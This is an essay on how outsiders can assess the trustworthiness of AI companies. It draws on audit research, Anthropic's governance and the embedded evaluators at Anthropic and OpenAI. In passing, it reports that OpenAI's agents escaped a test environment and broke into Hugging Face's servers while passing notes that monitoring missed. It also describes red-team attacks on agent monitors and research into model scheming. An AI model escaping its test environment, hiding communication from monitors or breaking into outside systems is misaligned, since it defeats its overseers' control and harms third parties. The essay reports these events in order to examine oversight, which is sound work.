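The philosopher Joe Carlsmith studied AI risk at Open Philanthropy, a charitable funder, for about seven years before leaving for Anthropic in late 2025. He explained his reasons in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*. He put the chance that AI destroys humanity's future in double digits. He thought that Anthropic had a serious chance of playing an important role in such a disaster, that no company had an adequate plan for building superintelligence safely, and that no private company should be able to impose this risk on everyone.

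He joined anyway, to help design the character of Anthropic's AI model, Claude. He expected the company to do more good than harm, because it could study dangerous behaviour in the most advanced models, set an example for rivals and support regulation. He thought a wiser and better coordinated world would not let any company build superintelligence yet, but he did not think this meant Anthropic should shut down while others carried on.

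Carlsmith was open about his doubts about Anthropic. Someone who met him would correctly judge him to be honest and worried, and might feel reassured that the company employs people like him. Carlsmith himself warned against this, since one argument he considered against joining was that it could lead people to trust Anthropic too much. He was wary of any case for the company that relied on it making very expensive sacrifices, and he wished he were more confident that it would drop out of the race if that became the right thing to do.

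Carlsmith's reasoning also shows how drift can happen without bad faith. "Someone else will build it anyway" may justify joining a company, but it can also justify each later compromise. As precautions, he published his main views before he joined, so that readers can compare them with what he writes later, and planned to keep his finances in a state that would let him leave. But he declined to promise that his views would never move towards his colleagues', because he might learn something. That is reasonable, but if his views did move, neither he nor anyone else could easily tell whether he had learned something or conformed.

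A reader asked an Anthropic employee why he was willing to take shares in a company whose safety he might have to judge. Speaking for himself, the employee answered that he couldn't remember ever thinking about his shares when he argued for something that would cost the company money, and that social surroundings distort people's views far more. Someone else replied that people don't notice everything that influences them. Both may be right, and if the social influence is stronger, giving up shares would solve only the smaller part of the problem.

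Carlsmith, discussing Anthropic's early reluctance to push the frontier, distinguished breaking a promise from benefiting from a sincere intention and later abandoning it. This distinction was missing from the argument over Samin's post. If the leaders broke a promise, that is a reason to doubt their other promises. But Carlsmith thought that Anthropic had made sacrifices to hold back, which suggested that the reluctance was real and later gave way to other considerations. In either case, investors and recruits who had relied on the intention were disappointed.

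### Telling drift from honest revision

A company that learns something new should change its rules, but a drifting company will usually also say it has learned something new. Outsiders can still look for facts that are more likely in one case than the other.

An organisation that revises a commitment honestly can often point to a condition it named beforehand. Anthropic had said it might relax its safeguards if a rival passed a danger threshold without equivalent ones. But when it dropped the pledge in February 2026, it wrote that the situation it feared, in which it paused while careless rivals went ahead, had "not yet arisen". It therefore changed the rule before it needed the exception. This counts somewhat against Anthropic, although announcing the change early is more candid than waiting for a crisis.

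It also matters whether a rule changes just as it becomes a burden. Anthropic narrowed its security standard in the month it had to meet that standard, which looks like drift. The delay in November 2026 is evidence against drift, because the company raised its standard when doing so would hold up its next model.

The overall direction of a company's rule changes is better evidence of drift than any single change. Suppose, using invented figures, that honest companies loosen a rule in half of their revisions and drifting companies in 90%, and that all other revisions tighten one. One loosened rule then has a likelihood ratio of 0.9/0.5, or 1.8, in favour of drift. Five in a row would have a ratio of about 19 if they were independent. A tightened rule has a ratio of 0.1/0.5, or 0.2, so one nearly cancels three loosened ones. Real changes differ in importance, but the example suggests counting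 all of a company's revisions instead of quoting the worst. The count would include changes that tighten the rules, such as Anthropic's decision in April 2026 to give the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to hold it to its mission, the power to demand outside review of its risk reports.

A company that believes its stated reason for a decision should act on that reason elsewhere. If Anthropic could not pause because its rivals would not, it should have been pushing hard for laws that bind them all. Williams and Freund judged in March 2026 that it was doing less than this reasoning called for. In November Amodei proposed a law under which the government could block dangerous training runs, which fits the reason much better. A stronger test will be how hard Anthropic lobbies once there is a bill that would cost it money. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*,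 finds its record so far mixed, with some sacrifices for safety and some failures to make them.

Outsiders should also ask whether they could tell if the company failed to meet the new rule. Anthropic replaced part of its old policy with a public list of safety goals, which it describes as ambitious but not binding, and it grades its own progress on them. Outside assessors could make those grades more credible if they have access to enough information.

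Employees can guard against drift by writing down in advance what would make them leave. The Anthropic employee who disputed Samin's sources had such a list. A private list may help its owner notice a slow change, but a friend who hears only that the employee still works there can't tell whether the company has avoided everything on the list or the employee has revised it. If a few outsiders had read a dated copy, they could check.

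## How well audits, boards and outside inspection reveal conduct

Outsiders who don't want to rely on anyone's character usually ask for an independent board, an audit or a right to inspect. These can mislead too, as FTX's clean audits did, so their value as evidence depends on how often an unsafe company would pass. Economists have measured this for pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat by repeating the auditors' work to see who had told the truth.

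### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

Gujarat requires its more polluting factories to have an environmental audit every year. A private auditor measures what comes out of the chimneys and drains and sends a report to the state regulator. Under the usual system the factory chooses the auditor and pays the fee, so an auditor who reports a violation may lose a customer.

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) describes a two-year experiment run with the regulator on 473 factories. About half carried on as before. For the rest, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Engineers repeated the measurements at some of the factories soon after the audit. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings had been accurate.

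Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories broke the limit for particulate matter (soot and dust), but 59% actually did. A suspicious number of their readings fell just below the limit. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report a reading as within the limit.

Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more truthfully at the factories where the researchers had changed the rules. Their character was the same at both sets of factories, so even someone who knew one of these auditors well would have needed to know who was paying for each report before deciding whether to believe it.

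These figures allow a rough comparison with the lie-detection experiments. Out of every 100 factories, 59 broke the limit and auditors reported 7 as violators. If auditors never accused a clean factory, 52 of the 59 violators (88%) got a clean report. The last row of the table assumes that the 80% improvement applied to these violators.

| Evidence | Good cases that pass | Bad cases that pass | Likelihood ratio | Belief after starting at 50% |
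|---|---|---|---|---|
| A stranger's statement seems honest | 61% | 53% | 1.15 | 53.5% |
| Clean audit, old system | 100% | 88% | 1.13 | 53% |
| Clean audit, new system | 100% | 18% | 5.7 | 85% |

When a factory chose and paid its own auditor, a clean audit was about as informative as a stranger's honest manner. The same audit was much stronger evidence under better rules.

Factories in the new system also cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, and the worst polluters cut theirs the most. The researchers changed how auditors were chosen, paid and checked all at once, so nobody can say how much each change contributed. It also helped that a second engineer could repeat a chimney reading within days.

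The same economists found a limit to this approach in *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018). They doubled how often the regulator's own inspectors visited some factories, choosing the extra visits at random. Compliance rose only slightly, because the inspectors were already using their judgement to visit the worst polluters. They estimated that visits chosen by the inspectors reduced pollution about three times as much as the same number of random visits. So it seems best to let inspectors decide where to look, as long as the company doesn't choose the inspectors.

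### What governance ratings predict

Several firms sell investors ratings of how well companies govern themselves, based on facts such as how many directors are independent and how easily shareholders can replace them. *Rating the Ratings* (2010), by Daines, Gow and Larcker, tested whether these ratings predicted later corrections to companies' accounts, shareholder lawsuits, profits, market value and share returns.

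The governance ratings predicted these outcomes too weakly to support the rating firms' claims. The firms also tended to disagree about the same company, which suggests they weren't all measuring good governance. The rating that did somewhat better than the others relied heavily on signs of trouble in the companies' accounts.

One likely reason is that governance features are easy to copy. Almost any company can appoint another independent director, and one that has just been in a scandal has more reason than most to do so. Bhagat and Black similarly found in 2002 that large American companies with more independent boards did not perform better.

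A board willing to dismiss a dishonest chief executive may be worth a lot to shareholders, but an outsider can't identify such a board by counting its directors.

### What makes an audit informative

An audit can only reassure people if it could have come out badly. Under Gujarat's old system, factory audits rarely came out badly, because a factory could punish an auditor for an unwelcome result by hiring someone else the next year. An unpaid auditor can face the same pressure if the company decides whether they can return.

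For an audit to reveal a company's conduct, the company must not control what the auditor sees. Theranos let visitors into its building but kept Kevin Hunter, a laboratory consultant for Walgreens, out of the laboratory. An auditor who reads only documents the company has prepared mostly learns whether they are consistent. Auditors learn more by running tests themselves, since the company may not know the results in advance.

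Readers of an audit need to know what the auditor examined and what the company refused to show. They also need a reason to believe the auditor. In Gujarat, the best reason was that engineers repeated part of the auditors' work. Much of the appeal of these safeguards is that they don't require the auditor to be an exceptionally good person.

### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic set up the Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023. As the company described it then, the trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic and choose their own successors. They hold a special class of shares that lets them elect and remove some directors, and Anthropic designed this power to grow until it covered a majority of the board. The company must also notify the trustees of certain major decisions.

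The trustees can elect directors, but they don't run the company and can't block the release of a model themselves. To stop a release, they would have to persuade or replace the directors, who would then have to overrule or dismiss Amodei. A large enough majority of shareholders can change the Trust's powers without the trustees' consent. Anthropic said the required majority would rise as the Trust became more powerful.

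An outsider can learn from Anthropic's published description of its governance who could stop Amodei, but not whether they would, since a company with timid trustees could publish the same description as one with stubborn trustees. OpenAI's board used its power to dismiss its chief executive, and he was back within a week. A decision in which Anthropic's trustees refused Amodei something he badly wanted would be much better evidence, though effective trustees might settle most disagreements in private and leave no record.

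Trustees also have to find out that something is wrong. Mattis was a director of Theranos and still got most of his information about its technology from Holmes. Anthropic's trustees have a newer power to demand outside review of risk reports. This may be more useful to them than some of their board seats, because it gives them a source of information that the chief executive doesn't control.

### What the AI Safety Index measures

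The nearest thing to a governance rating for AI companies is the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index. The editions published in 2025 sorted their indicators into six subjects:

- how companies assess risks
- the harm their current models do
- their written safety frameworks
- their plans for controlling far more powerful AI
- their governance and accountability
- what they disclose

A panel of experts reads the evidence and grades each company on each subject.

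Many of these indicators are based on what a company has published or promised, so a company can get credit for a good whistleblowing policy even if its staff are afraid to use it. Others use models' scores on safety tests that outsiders can repeat, which makes them more like the rating based on companies' accounts.

Nobody has shown that a company's grade on the Index predicts how often it will have a serious incident, and the Index covers too few companies to show it. With only nine, the correlation between grades and later safety records would have to be above about .67 before researchers could rule out chance by the usual standard. Even structured job interviews have a correlation of only about .42 with job performance. The Index is more useful for finding out which companies withhold a particular kind of information, since a reader can check that without trusting the grades.

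### The pledge to let evaluators in

A published framework leaves out most of what goes on inside an AI company. On 12 September 2026 Amodei promised to let outsiders watch. *Embedded evaluators* are outside assessors who work inside an AI company with access like an employee's. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) explains that they can observe models during training, follow decisions about those models and talk to staff.

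Outside evaluators had tested AI models for years, but often remotely and on terms a company could easily withdraw. Ough (2026) reports in *Will the AI labs let inspectors in?* that Amodei promised evaluators desks, access badges and a view of the company's training and safety procedures. They would be free to publish their key findings without Anthropic's editorial control, and to say what access they "received or didn't receive". Elon Musk and Sam Altman supported the plan within hours.

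Six days later, Anthropic announced its first new partner, the consulting firm Accenture. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of evaluation over five years. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, pointed out that Anthropic will pay Accenture, although Anthropic said pooled or government money would be better. Anthropic also admitted that no standards exist yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report.

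Anthropic was frank about the problem, but the arrangement still resembles the old system in Gujarat. Accenture may be bolder than a small firm of pollution auditors because it has many other clients and could survive losing this one, but it also stands to lose a very large contract.

In October Anthropic announced a different arrangement with METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests advanced AI models and takes no payment from the companies that make them. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) states that evaluators should be experts who hold no shares in the company and do not depend on it financially or operationally. It also states that the company cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious people or competitors, so it wants outsiders to see the evidence and report their conclusions.

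Six METR employees moved into Anthropic's offices, with company equipment and the use of internal tools. Boero (2026) reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions. However, the company can require them to remove certain sensitive details, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*. According to the same article, Irene Solaiman, head of policy at the AI company Hugging Face, said that the evaluators' expertise and tests that others can repeat matter as well as access.

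These terms are better than those METR had a few weeks earlier. Ten days after Amodei's pledge, METR (2026) published a note on its tests of the model Claude Opus 5.5. METR disclosed in the note that Anthropic had been able to review and edit the summary, though METR approved the final text. It had tested the model remotely for ten working days, using five tasks.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

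Before Amodei made his pledge, METR had begun a longer study of whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. If AI helps build the next AI, a company may have less and less time to find each model's problems before a stronger one replaces it.

METR's review of how fast Anthropic is improving its models lasted from 12 August to 29 October and took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). The team interviewed about 15 employees (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026). It also examined test scores for released and unreleased models, figures for computing power and staffing, and employee surveys. Anthropic could refuse individual requests. METR worked from records and interviews and did not ask to try the unreleased models itself (Brinsa, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*,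 2026).

METR reported on 5 November that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks, the kind with clear right answers, about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR considered the estimate very uncertain and would not have been surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3 times the earlier pace.

The public part of the argument uses Anthropic's version of an index that combines many tests into one score. Since October 2025 the score has grown 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from other developers, the figure fell to 1.4. That could mean Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate the recent growth, or that its models are less tuned to such tests than its rivals' models.

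METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the change. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current speed-up, though other causes had probably mattered more in late 2025.

This result is much more useful than an impression of the staff. It is a number with a stated range, and METR listed reasons why it might be too high or too low. It also seems to have changed the investigators' minds. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's team had not expected a substantial speed-up. Their surprise makes it less likely that they read the evidence to suit their expectations.

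The inspection also showed that Anthropic's public and private accounts differed. In its public risk report in August, the company described the speed-up from AI as significant but less than twofold. Brinsa reports that in the private version the company put its central estimate just below two and added that the true figure might plausibly exceed it. METR calculated from the private figures that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

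This could have happened without anyone lying. The figure of 1.97 is less than 2, and Anthropic thought its central estimate was more likely to be too high than too low. But the choice of words mattered, because Anthropic's safety policy treats a doubling as an early warning. The threshold applies when progress reaches twice its fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that the risk of catastrophe from its July models was low, but says those models might plausibly have crossed the threshold already.

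Anthropic said in the prospectus for its stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concluded that Anthropic had already met it. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the study or see the confidential version.

If a visitor had asked an Anthropic researcher in August whether AI had doubled the pace of research, the researcher could have given the company's public answer and sincerely believed it. METR learned more because it could read the private report and redo the calculations.

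### The evidence that Anthropic redacted

Readers cannot repeat most of the arithmetic in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which opens with a warning that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR "found most informative". Anthropic had the right to remove any information that was not already public. It told METR that it wanted to withhold confidential details that could help other AI developers move faster.

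METR was free to publish its main conclusions, disclose any redactions and say whether its findings depended on them. It also published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss. Bot Mutiny lists some of what is missing, including estimates of algorithmic progress, details of possible bottlenecks, and forecasts.

METR found no bottleneck that would clearly prevent a further speed-up, but readers can't see its reasons. It also warned that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to put it together. So readers are relying on METR's judgement of ambiguous evidence as well as its honesty.

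METR said that the public has to rely on METR's judgement more than it considers ideal. This brings back much of the problem the inspection was meant to solve, because trusting METR on the grounds that its staff seem honest and capable relies on the same sort of evidence as trusting Anthropic on those grounds.

Suppose there is a 20% chance that an evaluator would announce a certain conclusion whatever the hidden evidence showed, because of loyalty, pressure or poor judgement. Even if that evidence were perfect, the public would hear the conclusion at least 20% of the time when it was false, so the likelihood ratio could not be higher than 5. A reader who initially thought the conclusion was 50% likely to be true should therefore become at most 83% confident after hearing it. That is still far more confidence than anyone should gain from meeting staff over dinner. But learning that the evaluators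 had excellent access can't raise the reader's confidence above 83%, because the remaining doubt is about the evaluators.

The redactions are weak evidence about Anthropic, because a careful company would want to hide research secrets from less careful rivals and a careless one would want to hide them for profit. They are a change from METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI and, apart from any that METR noted, had no redactions important to its conclusions. But the new study covered the pace of research, which is more valuable to competitors, so the change may not mean that Anthropic has become more secretive.

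METR was going to examine how Anthropic divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable, but Anthropic dropped the check midway through the study, before METR had reached a conclusion. After OpenAI broke its promise to its Superalignment team, the division of computing power is an obvious thing to ask any AI company about, and staff who sincerely care about safety may not know the answer. Anthropic may have had an innocent reason to drop the check, such as secrecy before its listing. Without the figure, though, outsiders should not give the company credit for how much computing power it devotes to safety.

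Some of METR's other work gives readers more evidence. In March 2026 one of its staff finished three weeks of attacks on the systems that Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, and found several new weaknesses. A METR employee and a colleague from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, later did the same at OpenAI. Bot Mutiny reports that OpenAI says it has fixed the weaknesses that affected its working systems, but METR has not verified this. The company's engineers can reproduce a successful attack, so nobody has to take METR's word that the weakness exists.

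### OpenAI's agreements with four assessors

Altman promised in September that OpenAI would match Amodei's offer. On 16 November the company announced pilot agreements with four organisations. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes rules on conflicts of interest, cooling-off periods, disputes and publication.

Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models scheme against their developers, is sending six people to OpenAI for four months. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) lists their questions, including whether training encourages models to undermine human control and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind such an attempt. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a kind of training in which models learn from rewards. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, has six weeks to review OpenAI's own tests for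 deception and similar behaviour, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models, will write mainly for OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks this looks more like contract work than assessment. He cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. Goodfire is probably hard to influence with money if it refused that much, but a possible sale still makes its relationship with a company it assesses awkward.

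Mowshowitz praised the choice of assessors and was glad that OpenAI had acted voluntarily, but he objected that the agreements don't provide the employee-level access Altman promised. Assessors get only some of the resources that OpenAI's researchers use, depending on what each study needs. OpenAI presented the pilots as fulfilling an accord that AI companies had signed at the White House, and did not mention Altman's stronger promise. Mowshowitz took this as a sign that the company was backing away from that promise, though he hoped the pilots would lead to fuller access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) likewise describes the programme as much more restrictive than what Altman promised.

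He seems to be right about the gap. An employee can wander into a meeting or notice that a colleague has stopped mentioning a test. An assessor with a list of permitted files can only answer the questions somebody thought of when drawing up the list. The follow-up study in Gujarat suggests that inspectors are much less useful when they can't follow their suspicions. But four separate groups will look at OpenAI, so one may find a weakness that another misses.

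Under Apollo's terms, its staff may talk to OpenAI's employees but can't publish what they learn this way unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

There is a good case for this rule, since employees speak loosely and printing their remarks would mean publishing hearsay. But the rule also gives OpenAI some control over the most candid evidence an assessor is likely to hear. Suppose an engineer mentions that the team skipped a safety test to meet a deadline. Apollo can publish this if it finds in the records that the test is missing, but otherwise the public may learn only that OpenAI declined to confirm something. Readers should treat that kind of refusal like a refused technical check and ask for another check.

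OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. The distinction is sensible, but a finding can easily be both unfavourable and confidential. Apollo's right to explain the limits on its work has already proved useful. On 4 December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* reported that, according to Apollo, OpenAI had narrowed the pilot, possibly too much for it to reach a finding on its main questions. If the pilot finds no problem, readers will know not to treat that as a clean result.

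### Ties between evaluators and companies

Few people know how to evaluate the most advanced AI models, and many of those who do have worked for the companies that build the models or have friends there. Olson reports that sceptics of METR point to its many financial and personal ties with Anthropic, and that competitors may refuse to accept METR as a judge because of them. Safety organisations often hire former staff of OpenAI and Anthropic, use the two companies' models for free and take money from donors who worry about human extinction.

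Some of these ties are easy to trace. METR began as a project of the Alignment Research Center, whose founder, Paul Christiano, was one of the first trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. He left the Trust in 2024. During the recent study, one member of METR's team discussed a job with Anthropic, received an offer and declined it.

METR disclosed the job offer and had a colleague without that conflict review the team member's work. Chan and Huamani (2026) confirm in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR takes donations rather than fees, and METR's August 2026 funding update listed about $71 million in new commitments over six months. Anthropic gave METR free use of its models for the study, and METR used them mostly to analyse data. METR has enough money from donors to pay its staff without needing to please Anthropic.

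But METR does need Anthropic's permission to come back. METR noted that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. An auditor in Gujarat who lost a client could look for another factory, but only a handful of companies train the most advanced models. METR exists to evaluate such models, so losing access could hurt it more than losing a fee. The table compares these arrangements with those in Gujarat.

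| Arrangement | Who chooses the evaluator | Who pays | Who can check the evaluator's work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat, old system | The factory | The factory | Nobody, as a matter of routine |
| Gujarat, new system | A random draw | A central fund | Engineers who repeat some measurements |
| Accenture at Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic | No standards yet |
| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic | METR's donors | Readers, where Anthropic has not redacted the evidence |

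METR has solved the problem of payment better than Accenture has, but Anthropic chose both.

The best answer to doubts about METR is its record of publishing criticism of Anthropic. In February 2026 Anthropic reported that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) reviewed the report in May and found that it did not adequately support this conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a small survey of its own staff, and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed with the conclusion only because other evidence had appeared since. It recommended reading its original review instead of a later version that took account of Anthropic's planned corrections.

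METR's November finding that Anthropic was improving its models twice as fast is weaker evidence of METR's independence than it looks. The finding supported Amodei's argument for slowing the industry down, and it may have pleased investors in the month when the company planned to sell shares. METR's comments on the early-warning threshold and the dropped check were less welcome, so they are better evidence of whether METR is willing to annoy its host.

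METR also has possible biases in both directions. Friends at Anthropic and a wish to be invited back would make it too reassuring, while donors who fear a catastrophe might prefer alarming results. METR's ties to a company are therefore a reason for some caution when it says the company's risk is low, and a reason to take it more seriously when it criticises the company's evidence.

Evaluators with no ties to the AI companies may lack the expertise to judge their work. The Theranos board was full of distinguished people with no background in laboratory testing, and they were easy to impress. Olson mentions that some well-connected figures in Washington are thinking of starting their own evaluation firms. These firms might be more independent of the AI companies, but they would still need staff who can tell when a test has gone wrong, and would probably have to hire them from the same small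 group of people with ties to those companies.

It would be better to have a second group check the first, as the engineers did in Gujarat. METR (2026) did a little of this when it reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by one of its models. It read the unredacted text and judged the company's redactions against four criteria. Nobody does the same for METR's study of the pace of research. An organisation that Anthropic had not chosen could read the hidden evidence behind a few of METR's claims, picked at random, and say publicly whether it agreed, without publishing any secrets. Mowshowitz suggests that Congress should demand to see the full report, which would also work if Congress had staff who could understand it.

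In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic proposes that the law require every large developer to engage at least one qualified outside evaluator, who would publish a review of the developer's tests and risk reports. Governments and the industry would set standards for evaluators and make sure they had enough money and access. A company might then not have to pay its own evaluator, but it would apparently still choose which one to engage.

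## What staff surveys, resignations and disclosures reveal

METR interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees to learn what they knew about the company's research. Visitors who come away praising the staff have usually judged whether they are good people instead. A kind and candid engineer may not know that a team on another floor tested a model with its monitoring switched off, even if a vain and evasive colleague does.

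Researchers in other industries have found that employees' knowledge can predict accidents and misconduct to some extent, especially if somebody collects the views of many employees at once.

### Safety surveys and accidents

*Safety climate* is employees' shared view of how much priority their organisation gives to safety in practice. In a typical survey, researchers ask employees whether managers overlook safety rules when work falls behind schedule. They then compare the answers with injury records.

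In *Workplace Safety* (2009), Christian, Bradley and colleagues pooled studies comparing employees' ratings of workplace safety with accidents and injuries. Better ratings went with fewer accidents and injuries, with a correlation of −.39 for the shared ratings of whole work groups but only −.14 for individual employees' own ratings. One person's rating depends partly on their mood and their particular boss, and averaging across a group removes much of that influence. A visitor who asks one engineer about the company's safety culture is therefore getting the weaker kind of evidence.

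Accidents also affect the ratings. Someone who has just seen a colleague get hurt will probably think less of the employer's safety practices, so a survey taken afterwards partly reflects the accident. In *Safety Climate and Injuries* (2010), Beus, Payne and colleagues found that an organisation's ratings correlated −.24 with injuries after the survey and −.29 with injuries before it. Clarke's 2006 review found a consistent link only in studies that counted accidents after the survey. The reviews differ on which link is stronger, but in both, ratings predicted later accidents.

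A correlation of −.24 is modest. If ratings and injuries both follow a bell curve, a workplace in the better half for safety climate has about a 58% chance of being in the better half for later injuries. Safety climate ratings therefore predict injuries slightly better than unstructured interviews predict job performance.

These surveys may work less well at AI companies. Factory workers see near misses every month and are the ones who get hurt, so they know the dangers and have a reason to care. Nobody at an AI company has lived through the kind of catastrophe outsiders fear most. In 1985, the year before the Challenger disaster, many people working on the shuttle's boosters would probably have rated NASA's safety highly. Staff can still report on ordinary practice, such as whether managers cut tests short, and Beus and colleagues found that employees' view of management's commitment to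 safety was the most reliable predictor of injuries.

Someone on the AI risk forum wanted an anonymous survey to ask Anthropic's staff whether they would stop work if Amodei asked them to. Asking about past events would be more useful, for instance whether a manager had told them to skip a safety check in the past six months.

### Employee reviews and corporate misconduct

Employees also review their employers without being asked by researchers. In *Tone at the Bottom*, Campbell and Shang (2022) analysed reviews on Glassdoor, a website where people describe their workplaces anonymously. They identified language that tended to appear before a company broke the law, then tested whether it predicted violations at other times. It did, even after they accounted for factors outsiders could already see, such as a company's industry, performance and past violations.

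Few of these reviewers would have thought of themselves as whistleblowers. Someone who complains about impossible targets may be describing the conditions that lead to misconduct without knowing of any misconduct. Complaints from a company's former staff are therefore worth reading, even if none of them mentions safety.

But Campbell and Shang studied violations that regulators had recorded, and most of what people fear from AI companies is legal. Their method also needs more reviews than a safety team of 30 people will produce. Members of such a team may also worry that colleagues will recognise them from their reviews.

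### Who exposes fraud

In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010) examined alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Of the cases that the companies did not reveal themselves, employees exposed 17%, auditors 10% and the SEC 7%. Employees did better than the professionals whose job was to find fraud, as employees Tyler Shultz and Erika Cheung later did at Theranos.

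In 82% of the fraud cases with a named employee whistleblower, that person reported being fired, resigning under pressure or losing important responsibilities. Financial rewards made a large difference to whether employees came forward. In health care, where someone who exposes fraud against the government can claim a share of the money it recovers, employees brought 41% of the cases to light, compared with 14% in other industries.

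These figures cover only frauds that were discovered. The same three economists later estimated that about two-thirds of corporate frauds go undetected. So in most frauds, any employees who knew either kept quiet or failed to get anyone's attention.

### The argument that staff would leave

Some people think a company full of conscientious staff can't do anything terrible, because the staff would resign or tell the world. People make this argument about Anthropic in particular, since many of its staff left OpenAI in protest.

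The argument has some merit. Leaving OpenAI meant giving something up, which made it a more credible signal, and AI companies would struggle to replace their best researchers. Staff can also act together, which is safer for them than acting alone. In an October 2026 letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies, three dismissed safety researchers wrote that 394 of the company's employees had signed a petition called Pacing the Frontier. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models that September, but its agents had just escaped from a test environment again, so it is hard to know how much employees' views contributed to the decision.

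The largest staff revolt at an AI company came in November 2023, when OpenAI's employees threatened to leave. They wanted to reverse the board's decision to fire the chief executive, whom the board was supposed to hold to account. So staff have power, but they may not use it for safety.

For conscientious staff to act as a safeguard, at least some of them must:

1. see the problem
2. agree that it is a problem
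3. be able to afford to leave
4. be free to say why.

### Seeing a problem and agreeing that it is one

OpenAI's agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, an AI company, in July 2026. According to Gioino (2026), in *'We can't trust them completely'*, the agents had been passing notes to each other for months, and OpenAI's monitoring failed to flag what they were doing. When monitoring misses behavior like this, even conscientious engineers may not know they have a reason to resign.

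Some employees did see part of the problem. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, reports that twenty House Democrats wrote to Altman about it on 29 October. Citing the New York Times, they said that two employees had warned executives months before the break-in that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives reportedly replied that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. If this account is right, the company carried on after staff noticed the danger and spoke up. A visitor would have been right to be impressed by those two employees, but their vigilance would not have been a good reason to feel reassured about the company.

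Agreement between staff and outsiders is hard to reach because staff hear the company's reasons for each decision and outsiders mostly don't. In the forum discussion of Anthropic, one participant pointed out that every incident that looked bad from outside probably had an internal explanation employees found convincing. Those explanations may well be correct, but leaders who were fooling themselves would also offer explanations they believed. Staff who were not convinced are also more likely to have left.

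Researchers can even agree that the danger is extreme and still see no reason to stop. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, quotes Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic and stayed in his job after speaking publicly about the risk. Hubinger puts the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade at more than 10%. He also wrote that Anthropic is trying its best, but that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence".

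Hubinger has said publicly that the company has no plan for the hardest part of the problem, so outsiders should not read his continued employment as a sign that it has one. He may still be right to stay, since the company presumably needs people like him. His statement is much better evidence than an impression of him, because he is in a position to know and had no obvious commercial reason to say it.

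### Shares and the cost of leaving

AI companies pay their staff partly in shares that *vest*, meaning employees receive them over time. Someone who leaves early loses the unvested shares. Anthropic's planned stock market listing made these shares harder to give up in 2026, because employees could expect to sell them soon. Foreign staff may also depend on their employer for a visa.

OpenAI once put at risk shares that departing employees had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left in 2024, had to choose between nearly $2 million in vested shares and his freedom to criticise the company, according to Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*. He refused to sign a lifelong promise not to disparage OpenAI, and the company backed down after press coverage. Until then, outsiders who noticed how few former employees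 criticised OpenAI could not have known how many were staying silent to keep their shares.

Kokotajlo's refusal was strong evidence of his sincerity. It also suggests that staff with mortgages and less confidence in their own judgement were under a lot of pressure.

### Confidentiality and the law

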